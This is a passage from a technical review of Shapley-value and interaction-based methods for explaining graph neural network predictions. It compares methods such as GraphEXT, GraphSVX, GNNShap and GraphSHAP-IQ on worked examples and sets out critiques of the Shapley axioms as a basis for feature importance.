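Wu, Hao and Fan (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities*, also borrow the idea of externalities from economics. A game has externalities if a coalition's value depends on how the players outside it are grouped. Their explainer, GraphEXT, draws a random joining order and a random partition of the nodes into groups, and cuts all edges between groups. The nodes then leave their groups one by one, in that order, to join a new coalition $S$. A node's score is the resulting change in the value of $S$, averaged over many draws.

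The value of $S$ is the sum of the network's outputs for the connected pieces of $S$. Because $S$ is always one of the groups, the partition cuts only edges that lead out of $S$ or lie entirely outside it, and these don't affect its value. $S$ therefore has the same value as in Myerson's restricted game, however the other nodes are grouped. The weights of the groupings add to 1, so the formula reduces to the Shapley value of that game. This means that GraphEXT's exact scores, as defined, are Myerson values.

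Wu and colleagues justify adding up the pieces by arguing that a GNN processes each connected piece independently, so its output for a coalition is the sum of its outputs for the pieces. Message passing does treat the pieces independently once the absent nodes and their edges are removed. But whether the outputs add up depends on how the network pools its node vectors and turns them into a prediction. Wu and colleagues describe a network with average pooling and a multi-layer classifier that outputs probabilities, and the output of such a network for a coalition does not generally equal the sum of its outputs for the pieces.

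### What happens to the four axioms

All these values are efficient on a connected graph. The Hamiache-Navarro value is efficient because the full set of nodes has no neighbours, so its value never changes, and in the limit no surplus is left between any coalition and its neighbours. On a graph with several components, the Myerson value divides each component's output separately, so the total can differ from the network's output for the whole graph.

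The other three axioms depend on the game to which one applies them. The Myerson value satisfies all of them in the restricted game, because there it is a Shapley value. In the original game with zero-filling, it can break each one:

- **Symmetry.** Suppose a network on the path 1–2–3 outputs 1 whenever at least two nodes are present. The nodes are interchangeable, but their Myerson values are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, because nodes 1 and 3 need node 2 to connect them.
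- **Dummy.** Node 4 in the five-node example never changes the output but scores 0.1.
- **Monotonicity.** If retraining removed the 0.3 effect of nodes 3 and 5, node 4's marginal contributions would still all be zero, but its score would fall from 0.1 to 0.

The Hamiache-Navarro value can break these axioms even in the restricted game. Nodes 1 and 2 in the five-node example are interchangeable in both games but score 0.15 and 0.3. The dummy axiom fails on a ring of four nodes, with node 2 between nodes 1 and 3, when the network outputs 1 only if nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all present. Node 4 adds nothing to any coalition in either game, but it scores 1/12. It connects nodes 1 and 3 by a second route, so the coalition {1, 3, 4} receives part of the surplus from cooperating with node 2. Monotonicity fails in the same example. Node 4 would contribute just as little in a game where every coalition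 earned nothing, but its score there would be 0.

Three other axioms replace the dropped ones and determine the Hamiache-Navarro value. Associated consistency requires a node to have the same score in a game and in its associated game. The inessential game axiom gives each node the value it has alone when cooperation produces no surplus, and continuity rules out sudden jumps in the scores. Associated consistency does the most to determine the value, but it is hard to see why an explanation should satisfy it unless one already accepts this way of sharing surplus.

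Bui and colleagues prove that five axioms determine the Myerson-Taylor index. The first is the usual linearity axiom, and the second, component efficiency, now covers the scores of single nodes and pairs together. Under the third, which replaces the dummy axiom, a node that adds only its own value to every connected coalition gets that value and has no interactions. Under coalitional fairness, which replaces symmetry, changing the value of just one connected coalition changes the scores of all pairs inside it equally. The fifth axiom prevents a joint effect of many nodes from being credited to sets smaller than $k$.

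| Value | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson, GraphEXT | kept on connected graphs | restricted game only | restricted game only | restricted game only |
| Hamiache-Navarro | kept on connected graphs | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Myerson-Taylor, $k = 2$ | kept, over nodes and pairs | changed to coalitional fairness | changed to cover interactions | holds for $\delta_{ij}$ in the restricted game |

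### When the dispute disappears

Defenders of merged-player scores can reply that these scores already reflect the graph. The Shapley weights ignore edges, but the marginal contributions they multiply come from message passing along those edges. The weights cannot create a joint effect between two distant nodes if the network has none.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that SubgraphX uses the graph when it limits the players to an $L$-hop neighbourhood, but object that the coalitions within that neighbourhood still get weights based on size alone. They add that in deep networks $L$ can exceed the width of the graph, in which case the limit excludes nothing. These are fair criticisms of the cutoff, but they don't affect the argument about marginal contributions. Bui and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own approach. The restricted game lets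 all nodes in a connected piece cooperate, however far apart they are, while a GNN passes messages only as far as its layers allow.

The choice of game may also matter less for merged players than for single nodes. In the five-node example, applying the merged-player formula to the restricted game gives {1, 2, 3} a score of 0.7, compared with 0.75 under zero-filling and no restriction. The scores of {3, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4} are 0.5 and 0.45 in both games.

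For some networks, the two sides agree exactly. Suppose that absent nodes are deleted, that the readout is a sum, that the output layer is linear, and that the empty graph has an output of zero. Let a coalition $S$ consist of the connected pieces $K_1, \dots, K_d$. No edges remain between the pieces, so in every layer a node's vector depends only on its own piece and is the same as if the other pieces were missing. The readout adds up the vectors over all the nodes, which is the same as adding them up within each piece and then adding the results. A linear output layer with weights $w$ preserves this sum:

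$$v(S) = w \cdot \sum_{i \in S} h_i^{(L)} = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\, w \cdot \sum_{i \in K_k} h_i^{(L)} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} v(K_k)$$

The right-hand side is $v_G(S)$, so the original and restricted games are identical and have the same Shapley values. If the output layer also adds a constant, subtracting the output for the empty graph removes it. The argument assumes that no layer mixes information across the whole graph, for example by normalising over all its nodes.

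The weights in the three-node path show the same thing. If the output for disconnected pieces is the sum of their separate outputs, node 1 contributes the same amount when it joins node 3 as when it joins no other node. The Shapley weights for these two cases, 1/6 and 1/3, then add up to 1/2, which is the Myerson weight. Chen and colleagues' claim about C-Shapley depends on the same condition. The Hamiache-Navarro value does not match the Shapley and Myerson values under this condition, because it splits even a connected joint effect unequally.

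The five-node network meets the condition if absent nodes are deleted, and its Shapley values then equal its Myerson values. Zero-filling breaks the condition, because {3, 5} has a value of 0.3 while {3} and {5} each have a value of zero. In this example, choosing between the Shapley and Myerson values amounts to choosing between zero-filling absent nodes and deleting them.

Softmax breaks the condition even with node deletion. Suppose a two-class network gives the empty graph a probability of 0.5, and each of two separate pieces raises the class score by 2. Either piece alone raises the probability by 0.38 and both together raise it by 0.48, but the restricted game would assign the pair 0.76. Using the class score before the softmax, as Muschalik and colleagues do, avoids this. Mean pooling also breaks the condition, because the average over two separate pieces is not the sum of their averages.

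With max pooling, the restricted game can give results that are hard to defend. Suppose a ring carries two nitro groups, each group and the ring is a player, and the network outputs 1 if either group is present. The Shapley value gives each group 1/2 and the ring 0. In the restricted game, the two groups are disconnected without the ring, so their values add up to 1 + 1 = 2, which is more than the network ever outputs. Adding the ring connects them, and the value drops to 1. The Myerson value therefore gives each group 2/3 and the ring −1/3, and the Hamiache-Navarro value gives the ring −1/2, even though the ring has no effect on the network's output.

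In the main tests of GStarX by Zhang and colleagues, all six networks used mean or max pooling, and the value function was a probability. The restricted scores are therefore based on sums of separate predictions that can differ from the network's own output for a disconnected coalition. Someone who doubts that such coalitions are realistic inputs may accept this difference, but the scores then no longer divide credit according to the network's output for each coalition. When the network's output for a coalition is the sum of its outputs for the connected pieces, Myerson's restriction doesn't change the scores, and the formula for connected sets gives the ordinary Shapley values exactly.

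## The case for scoring nodes, edges and their interactions first

Merging nodes into one player changes the game, and so does restricting which nodes may cooperate. Other researchers keep the ordinary game, with small units such as nodes or edges as the players. They work out what these units contribute, separately and jointly, and then look for the important substructure.

### Fitting a simple model to the network

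*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) uses the regression that Lundberg and Lee proved equivalent to the Shapley formula. It mainly explains predictions about a single node, such as the subject of one paper in a citation network. The players are that node's features and the nodes around it. GraphSVX switches off a feature by setting it to its average over the dataset, and switches off a neighbouring node by cutting that node's edges.

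Cutting edges can stop a distant node's messages from reaching the node being explained. This happens, for example, when a coalition includes a node three edges away but none of the nodes in between. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path and gives the nodes between them average features, so they pass messages on without adding information.

GraphSVX runs the network on many coalitions and fits Lundberg and Lee's sum of one number per player to the outputs, weighting each coalition as they do. The fitted sum is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network. In the five-node example, coalitions of one or four nodes have a weight of 0.2 each, and coalitions of two or three nodes have a weight of 0.067 each. Fitting the model to all 32 coalitions gives the exact Shapley values, 0.2, 0.2, 0.35, 0 and 0.15. Fitting has a practical advantage when coalitions are sampled, because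 every run of the network helps to estimate every player's score, while a marginal contribution takes two runs and informs only one score.

Duval and Malliaros prove that the fitted numbers are Shapley values if the network is linear and the features are independent. Few GNNs meet these conditions, but the proof uses them only to equate the output for average features with the average output over all possible features. Without these conditions, a fit to all coalitions still gives the Shapley values of the game in which absent features take average values.

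GraphSVX takes another shortcut that has a larger effect. It samples coalitions of features with no neighbours present, and coalitions of neighbours with all features present. For ten features and ten neighbours, this reduces the number of coalitions from about a million to 2,048. But if a prediction depends on one feature and one neighbour being present together, the feature adds nothing while the neighbours are absent. The neighbour therefore gets all the credit, although the symmetry axiom requires an equal split.

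For a prediction about a whole graph, GraphSVX scores either nodes or features. When it explains a prediction about a single node, it can reduce computation by ignoring everything more than $L$ edges away. Muschalik and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for whole graphs, because the readout takes in every node.

### Edges as players

*GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) uses the same kind of regression with edges as the players. Each direction of an edge is a separate player, since a message from node 3 to node 4 differs from one from 4 to 3. GNNShap explains only predictions about single nodes, but its choice of players also works well on the five-node example. If all the node features stay in place, the 0.6 requires the messages from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 2. The 0.3 requires the messages from 3 to 4 and from 5 to 4. The first two messages score 0.3 each, the next two score 0.15 each, and the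 remaining four score 0.

With edges as the players, the two joint effects share no player. Each effect involves two edges that meet at the node where the network combines the signals. When nodes were the players, node 3's score mixed the two effects and node 4 scored 0.

GNNShap also samples coalitions differently from GraphSVX, which starts with the smallest and largest ones because they have the highest individual weights, and often runs out of samples before it reaches the middle. Medium-sized coalitions have less weight individually, but there are far more of them. The coalitions of $s$ out of $n$ players have a combined weight of $(n-1)/(s(n-s))$. With 30 players, coalitions that include or leave out at most three players have only 49% of the total weight, excluding the empty and full coalitions. GNNShap draws from every size in proportion to its combined weight.

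To isolate the effect of sampling, Akkas ran GraphSVX's sampling rule inside GNNShap's code, with 10,000 samples for each rule. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers linked by citations, deleting the 30% of edges with the lowest scores changed the predicted probability by 0.062 under GraphSVX's rule and by 0.009 under GNNShap's. Deleting the ten highest-scoring edges changed it by 0.200 under GraphSVX's rule and by 0.206 under GNNShap's. The middle-sized coalitions therefore helped a lot to identify unimportant edges but very little to find the most important ones.

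GNNShap explained 100 Cora predictions in 6.7 seconds, while the original GraphSVX took 908. GraphSVX's rule took only 24 seconds when run in GNNShap's code, so most of the difference comes from faster software. Akkas acknowledges that the sampling does not guarantee the accuracy of the scores.

### What negative scores add

Edge scores can be negative, so they can show which edges make a prediction worse. In *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas, 2025), one paper in Cora has a citation link whose score is negative and larger in absolute value than any other. Deleting that link improves the prediction.

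To test more widely whether the sign of a score matters, Akkas averaged each edge's scores over the predictions it can affect and deleted the edges with the lowest averages. On Cora, deleting 80% of the edges reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Accuracy fell much further when Akkas ranked the edges by absolute value instead, so that harmful edges counted as important. The sign is therefore informative, at least when scores are averaged over many predictions. The test provides weaker evidence about whether an edge's score in any one explanation is right.

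### Shapley interactions

Scores for single nodes or edges still don't show which ones act together. Shapley interactions, which game theorists introduced in the 1990s, also score sets of players. The user picks an order $k$, every set of up to $k$ players gets a score, and the scores add up to the prediction. Order 1 gives the Shapley values, and the highest order, $k = n$, gives the dividends, one for each possible set.

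Between these extremes, there are several ways to compress large joint effects into smaller sets. One starts from the Shapley interaction index, which averages the joint contribution of a set $S$ over all backgrounds. In terms of dividends, it is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{d(T)}{|T| - |S| + 1}$$

The weights are the same as in the merged-player score, but the sum includes only effects that depend on every member of $S$. These indices don't add up to the prediction, so a variant called k-SII corrects the scores of the smaller sets. The Shapley-Taylor index, which the Myerson-Taylor index builds on, instead splits each larger dividend equally among its subsets of size $k$.

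The table compares these scores for the five-node example.

| Set | Shapley value | k-SII, order 2 | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| {4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {5} | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, each | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| {3, 5} | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | – | – | – | 0.6 |
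| Total | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last column describes the network completely, with dividends of 0.6 for {1, 2, 3} and 0.3 for {3, 5}. It also distinguishes this network from the one that adds fixed amounts for nodes 1, 2, 3 and 5. That network has the same Shapley values, but only single nodes have nonzero dividends.

Scores of order 2 are harder to interpret. Under k-SII, {1, 2} has the same score as {3, 5}, although nodes 1 and 2 have no effect without node 3. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 each score −0.1, but none of them ever lowers the output. Their scores are negative only to correct for counting a three-node effect in three pairs.

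### Which interactions must be zero

GraphSHAP-IQ, the method of Muschalik and colleagues, relies on their proof that most dividends are zero in certain networks.

The proof begins with the final vector of one node $u$. Let $v_u(T)$ be that vector when only the nodes in $T$ are present. Its dividend for a set $S$ is

$$d_u(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_u(T)$$

If $S$ contains a node $j$ more than $L$ edges from $u$, we can pair each subset $T$ that lacks $j$ with $T \cup \{j\}$. Information from $j$ cannot reach $u$ in $L$ layers, so the vector is the same for both subsets. The two terms have opposite signs and cancel, so the whole sum is zero.

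The next step requires linear pooling and a linear output layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of the nodes' final vectors, plus perhaps a constant, and its dividends are the same weighted sum of the nodes' dividends. If $S$ does not fit inside the $L$-hop neighbourhood of any node, every term is zero, so the dividend of $S$ is zero. With a non-linear output layer, this dividend may be non-zero because the layer can combine signals from nodes whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. For the same reason, the theorem applies to the class score but not to the softmax probability.

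The layers themselves can be non-linear, so the five-node network qualifies. It has one layer, and its largest neighbourhoods are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. Sets such as {1, 4} and {2, 5} fit in none of them, so their dividends must be zero. The set {3, 5} fits in node 4's neighbourhood, so the theorem allows nodes 3 and 5 to have a joint effect even though they are not connected.

GraphSHAP-IQ has four steps:

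1. List every subset of every node's $L$-hop neighbourhood.
2. Run the network once for each listed subset, with average features for the absent nodes.
3. Calculate the dividends of the listed subsets from these outputs.
4. Convert the dividends into Shapley values or interactions of the chosen order.

Step 3 needs no further runs because every subset of a listed set is also on the list. With zero-filling, the five-node example takes 16 runs, including one for the blank graph, instead of 32. Those 16 runs give the two non-zero dividends, from which every number in the table above can be calculated.

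### The cost of exact scores

If $N_i$ is the $L$-hop neighbourhood of node $i$, including $i$ itself, the number of runs is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2^{|N_i|} \;\le\; n \cdot 2^{\max_i |N_i|}$$

For neighbourhoods of a fixed maximum size, the number of network runs grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. The bound counts some subsets more than once, so the actual number is lower. A two-layer network needs only 432 runs on a path of 30 nodes. If 29 nodes are all linked to one hub, however, the hub's neighbourhood is the entire graph and the method saves no runs.

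Each extra layer enlarges the neighbourhoods. If no atom has more than three bonds, at most 10 atoms lie within two bonds of any atom, counting itself, but up to 22 lie within three. The bound therefore rises from about a thousand runs per atom to about four million. Muschalik and colleagues found the same pattern on eight chemical and biological datasets. For four of them, the table shows roughly how many times fewer runs GraphSHAP-IQ needed than a full enumeration.

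| Dataset | Average number of nodes | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |

PROTEINS and COX2 have graphs of similar average size, but those in PROTEINS are about four times as dense, and GraphSHAP-IQ saves far less computation on them. For one mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms, it needed 7,693 runs of the graph neural network instead of about a billion. Some graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 runs when the network had one or two layers. For neighbourhoods with more than 23 nodes, the researchers used the bound to estimate the number of runs.

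When exact scores are infeasible to compute, GraphSHAP-IQ can leave out the dividends of sets above a chosen size. This worked better than general sampling methods when most joint effects involved few nodes. It would be a poor choice for the benzene network, whose largest positive effect involves six nodes.

The linearity assumptions seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Muschalik and colleagues trained three common types of GNN under these assumptions and reached accuracies comparable to published results. On mutagenic molecules, the low-order scores highlighted the nitro groups whether or not the readout was linear.

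The interactions also showed, as node scores could not, that the nitrogen atom in the 30-atom molecule's nitro groups contributed less by itself than through its joint effects with the oxygens. For pyridine, which has a nitrogen in place of one of benzene's six carbons, the network correctly predicted "not benzene". The nitrogen had a high Shapley value but a dividend of zero, so its influence came entirely from combinations with other atoms. By contrast, when a GNN predicted how chlorine spreads through a water network, most of the effects came from single nodes, and interactions added little.

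### Surrogates, rings and quantum circuits

*TN-SHAP-G* uses a more flexible surrogate than GraphSVX's sum of separate contributions. Each node has a small table of numbers, with one index for whether the node is present and one for each of its edges. The surrogate estimates the output for any coalition by multiplying entries from these tables and summing over the edge indices. This structure, called a tensor network, can represent joint effects, and the size of the edge indices limits how complex those effects can be.

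The method then calculates Shapley values from the surrogate without further sampling. To score a node, it gives each of the other nodes the same probability $t$ of being present, calculates the node's expected contribution, and averages that over $t$ from 0 to 1. For node 3 in the five-node example, the expected contribution is $0.6t^2 + 0.3t$, and its average is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35.

On molecules small enough for exact calculation, the cosine similarity between estimated and exact scores was above 0.99 for Shapley values and about 0.96 for pairwise interactions, where 1 means that the scores are proportional. Larger sets are harder to estimate. If the surrogate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on every coalition, a Shapley value can be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon$, but the interaction index of $k$ nodes can be wrong by up to $2^k\varepsilon$. For sets of three, the similarity was only 0.48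 at first, but rose to 0.91 when the researchers changed how they sampled coalitions.

The TN-SHAP-G surrogate took 198 seconds for one explanation of a small molecule, compared with 12 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ. The two methods took almost the same time for 20 explanations of the same molecule, and the surrogate was faster on average only beyond that number. This comparison favours TN-SHAP-G, because it counts GraphSHAP-IQ's full running time for every explanation, although the dividends from the first run are enough to compute all the later ones. The surrogate is more useful for networks that GraphSHAP-IQ can't handle exactly, such as those with non-linear readouts.

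Papillon and Miolane (2026), in *TopoSHAP*, add larger units to the list of players. They study networks that represent rings as well as atoms and bonds, and each of these can be a player. A ring can then have its own score while its atoms stay separate. However, the standard way of building such a network gives each ring the sum of its atoms' features, so a coalition without the atoms can still contain much of their information through the ring. When Papillon and Miolane gave all rings the same constant features, the explanations from their greedy search overlapped more with known motifs on three of four datasets.

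They also tested TopoSHAP on ordinary molecular graphs. On all four datasets, the atoms with the highest Shapley values overlapped the known motif more than the subgraphs from SubgraphX did. The average overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 against 0.34 on Mutagenicity and 0.86 against 0.80 on Benzene. On one of the other datasets, the difference was within the variation between training runs. These results suggest that simple node scores can find motifs well, at least when the motif's size is known in advance.

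TopoSHAP's speed-up of 64 to 112 times over SubgraphX is for its greedy search, which repeatedly removes the player whose removal lowers the output least and uses no Shapley values. Calculating the Shapley scores took 3.3 to 4 seconds per molecule, compared with 21 to 52 seconds for SubgraphX.

*QGShap* proposes a quantum algorithm that needs about $1/\varepsilon$ queries for an error of $\varepsilon$, where ordinary sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$. But the procedure first runs the GNN on every coalition, after which the ordinary formula gives the exact Shapley values with simple arithmetic. The tests used graphs of at most eight nodes, which have at most 256 coalitions, and took 31 and 42 hours on a simulator. They show that the circuit can reproduce Shapley values, but not that it reduces the computation needed.

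### From a list of effects to a subgraph

Once computed, the dividends are enough to score every candidate subgraph in the same game without running the network again. The output for the candidate alone is the sum of the dividends inside it. The drop in output when the candidate is removed is the sum of all dividends that involve any of its nodes. The merged-player score follows from the formula for splitting dividends. For {3, 4, 5} in the five-node example, these scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5.

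This could help SubgraphX too. At 200 runs per score, SubgraphX could sample only 38 scores with the 7,693 runs for the 30-atom molecule. GraphSHAP-IQ can use the same runs to compute the exact merged-player score of every candidate, provided that the network has a linear readout and the game uses the class score instead of the probability.

The list also shows how motifs interact. If two nitro groups together produce an output of 1, their Shapley values are the same whether either one alone is enough or both are needed, but the pair's dividend is −1 if one is enough and 1 if both are needed.

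The theorem can rule out some joint effects in advance. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, an oxygen in one nitro group is seven bonds from an oxygen in the other, so no atom is within three bonds of both. A three-layer GNN with a linear readout therefore cannot have a joint effect that needs all six atoms of the two groups. Smaller parts of the groups can still have joint effects. The two nitrogens, for example, are five bonds apart, so some ring carbons lie within three bonds of both.

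The main drawback is that a list of thousands of dividends is too long for anyone to read as an explanation, and a trained network rarely has only two that matter. Someone has to choose a maximum order or a cutoff, because the axioms don't determine either. The five-node example shows how a low maximum order can produce misleading negative scores.

The list also may not point to one connected subgraph. In the five-node example, the largest dividend belongs to {1, 2, 3}, which is connected and would make a good explanation. The next largest belongs to {3, 5}, whose nodes are not adjacent. Showing only those two nodes correctly identifies whose features matter, but it hides node 4, where their signals meet. With edges as players, the same effect belongs to the edges 3–4 and 4–5, which form a connected subgraph.

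## The case that the axioms do not make an explanation good

The scoring methods described so far differ in which players and coalitions they include, but each divides a value function. The axioms constrain the division but not the choice of value function. Scores can therefore satisfy every axiom and still not measure what the reader of an explanation wants to know. Critics have mostly made this point about models with tabular inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and age, so we need to check whether each argument also applies to subgraphs of a GNN's input.

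### Extra players and equal shares

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) starts with a model that has two features, A and B, and adds a third, C, that always equals B. C adds no information, but it counts as another player. Suppose the value function is 1 when A and B are both known and 0 otherwise. Before C is added, A and B score 1/2 each. Afterward, knowing C is as good as knowing B, so A scores 2/3 and B and C score 1/6 each. B and C together now score 1/3, less than the 1/2 that B scored before, although the model's predictions are the same.

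On graphs, scores also depend on what counts as a player. Node 3 in the five-node example scores 0.35 when every node is a player. If nodes 1 and 2 count as one player, only two players share the 0.6, and node 3's score rises to 0.45. A chemist may have good chemical reasons to treat a nitro group as one player instead of three, but those reasons do not follow from the axioms.

Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies together independent features with mean zero. Any coalition that lacks a feature has an expected output of zero, so all $d$ features score $f(x)/d$, even if one of them is a hundred times larger than the rest. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 share their 0.6 equally for the same reason. This objection is weaker against subgraph scores, because {1, 2, 3} receives the whole 0.6 when it is one player.

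Critics also object to additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) ask why importance should be additive when features interact. Young's theorem answers this objection by deriving the same scores with monotonicity in place of additivity. But Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask why a feature's importance should depend on every possible submodel, and Young's theorem doesn't answer that, because monotonicity also refers to every coalition.

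The efficiency axiom makes Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Kumar and colleagues argue that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that the baseline may not match any alternative they have in mind. If atoms are removed by setting their features to zero, the baseline for a molecule is a set of bonds between atoms of no element. A chemist would more likely want to know why the molecule is mutagenic when a similar one is not.

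The value function can be changed to suit that question. If the two compounds have the same skeleton, absent atoms can take the features of the corresponding atoms in the other compound. The scores then add up to the difference between the two predictions.

### A high score and a good selection

A subgraph explainer selects part of a graph, and in *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy games to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against selection. One game involves a shared taxi. In a version with fares of 3, 7 and 10, a coalition's value is the fare of whoever travels furthest, and the Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. The third passenger alone accounts for the full 10, so a selection needs nobody else. The other two still have positive scores because each adds value to some coalitions that lack the third.

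The ranking can also favor the wrong set. Suppose a molecule has three adjoining parts, A–B–C. The network outputs 0.7 if B, C or both are present without A, and adding A raises the output to 1. A alone does nothing. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the two highest-scoring parts are B and C. Together they give only 0.7, while A and B give 1.

Merging parts into one player does not solve this. {B, C} adds 0.7 if it joins before A and 1 if it joins after, so its score is the average, 0.85. {A, B} adds 1 if it joins before C but only 0.3 if it joins after, so its score is 0.65. With exact scores and a limit of two parts, SubgraphX would choose {B, C}.

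That choice is a mistake only if the explanation should be enough for the prediction by itself. Removing B and C lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing A and B lowers it only to 0.7, so {B, C} is the better choice if the explanation should be the part that the prediction needs. The merged-player score averages over the case where only the candidate is present and the case where only the candidate is absent, so readers can't tell which one decided the ranking. Reporting the output in each case would take two more runs of the network.

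Fryer and colleagues also find that the result depends on the choice of game. In their simulations, SAGE's dataset-wide scores were better for selecting features than Lundberg and Lee's. But using dataset-wide scores does not transfer directly to a GNN explanation, which concerns one prediction.

### High scores for irrelevant parts

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of feature relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is irrelevant if no minimal sufficient set contains it.

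Their main example is a decision tree with four binary features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. It outputs 0 for an input of four zeros. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 guarantees this output and fixing fewer features does not, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

The value function in this example is the average output when a coalition's features are fixed and the rest vary at random. Fixing feature 1 at 0 doubles the average from 3/16 to 3/8, because the tree can output 1 only when feature 1 is 0. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.1719 and the three relevant features have −0.1198 each, so feature 1 has the largest score in absolute terms even though it is irrelevant. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because feature 1 changes the average.

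Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a higher absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, and the rate is lower when counted by individual input. The problem occurred in about 10% of these cases, and an irrelevant feature had the top score in only 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals are possible with any number of features.

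A smaller example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) suggests that GNNs have the same problem even with zero-filling, which doesn't average over random inputs. We can restate it for two adjoining subgraphs, P and Q, each treated as one player. If P is present, the class score is 1 regardless of Q. If P is absent, the score is 1.5 with Q and −0.5 without it.

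In the full graph, P alone guarantees the class score of 1, so Q is irrelevant. But P adds 1.5 if it joins first and −0.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Q adds 2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1. A search for the subgraph with the highest Shapley value would choose Q. A small network with ReLU units can compute this function, so the argument carries over to GNNs.

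A defender can reply that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that it is hard to imagine a meaning for such scores that would not mislead people. The scores do have a meaning, since Q adds 1 on average over the two joining orders. But few readers would expect the "most important subgraph" to make no difference to the output when P is present.

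The critics have since narrowed their claim. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the failures to the value function alone and keep the Shapley value. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and the 2026 paper take the same position. One of their replacement value functions gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, features 2, 3 and 4 in the decision tree score 1/3 each and feature 1 scores 0. In the graph example, P scores 1 and Q scores 0.

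The dispute is therefore no longer about the axioms, which both sides accept. For a GNN, the new value function would take far more computation. Checking that 10 atoms of a 30-atom molecule guarantee the prediction would mean considering about a million combinations of the other 20, and the Shapley formula needs such a check for every coalition. The new value function also ignores how close a coalition comes to guaranteeing the prediction, giving 0 to those that fall just short and those that fall far short.

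### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether scores help someone predict how a model would respond to a changed input. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise their chance of approval. The theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency, which they call completeness, and a form of linearity. Their linearity condition requires that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

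The proof is easiest to understand with a single feature. By efficiency, the feature's score is the model's output at the actual input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. We can keep the model the same near the actual input and change its outputs further away to give the average, and therefore the score, any value. So a model whose output rises with the feature near the actual input can have the same score as one whose output falls there.

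Someone who has only the scores cannot tell the two models apart. A test for distinguishing rising models from falling ones has two worst-case success rates, one for each kind. By the theorem, these rates add up to at most 1, so no such test does better than a coin flip.

Worst cases need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Shapley-based scores were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images.

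The theorem applies to graphs when nodes have continuous features. If an atom's features include its partial charge, a reader can't tell from the atom's high score whether a slightly larger charge would raise the prediction. Merging atoms into a subgraph doesn't help, because the proof uses sums of one-feature functions, for which the subgraph's score is the sum of its atoms' scores.

However, subgraph explanations usually concern whether a part is present, which has only two possible values. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous inputs, and expect the same result for discrete inputs only if those inputs can take more than a few values. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that Shapley values are useless for judging whether removing a subgraph would matter. The scores can still mislead, as in the earlier variant, where node 4 scored 0 even though removing it from the full graph raised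 the output by 0.1.

They propose defining the question and then querying the model directly. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a given sensitivity more than 90% of the time. One additional run of the GNN is enough to measure the effect of removing a particular subgraph.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a theorem, with a computer-checked proof, about strongly correlated features. Equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so no complete ranking can be faithful to each model and also stay the same across all of them. Atoms that nearly always occur together, such as those of a nitro group, could cause the same problem when someone retrains a GNN. But the theorem applies to every ranking method, so it gives no reason to prefer an alternative to the Shapley value,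 and an explanation of one trained network doesn't have to hold for another. Treating the whole group as one player also avoids ranking its atoms.

### What counts as an absent node

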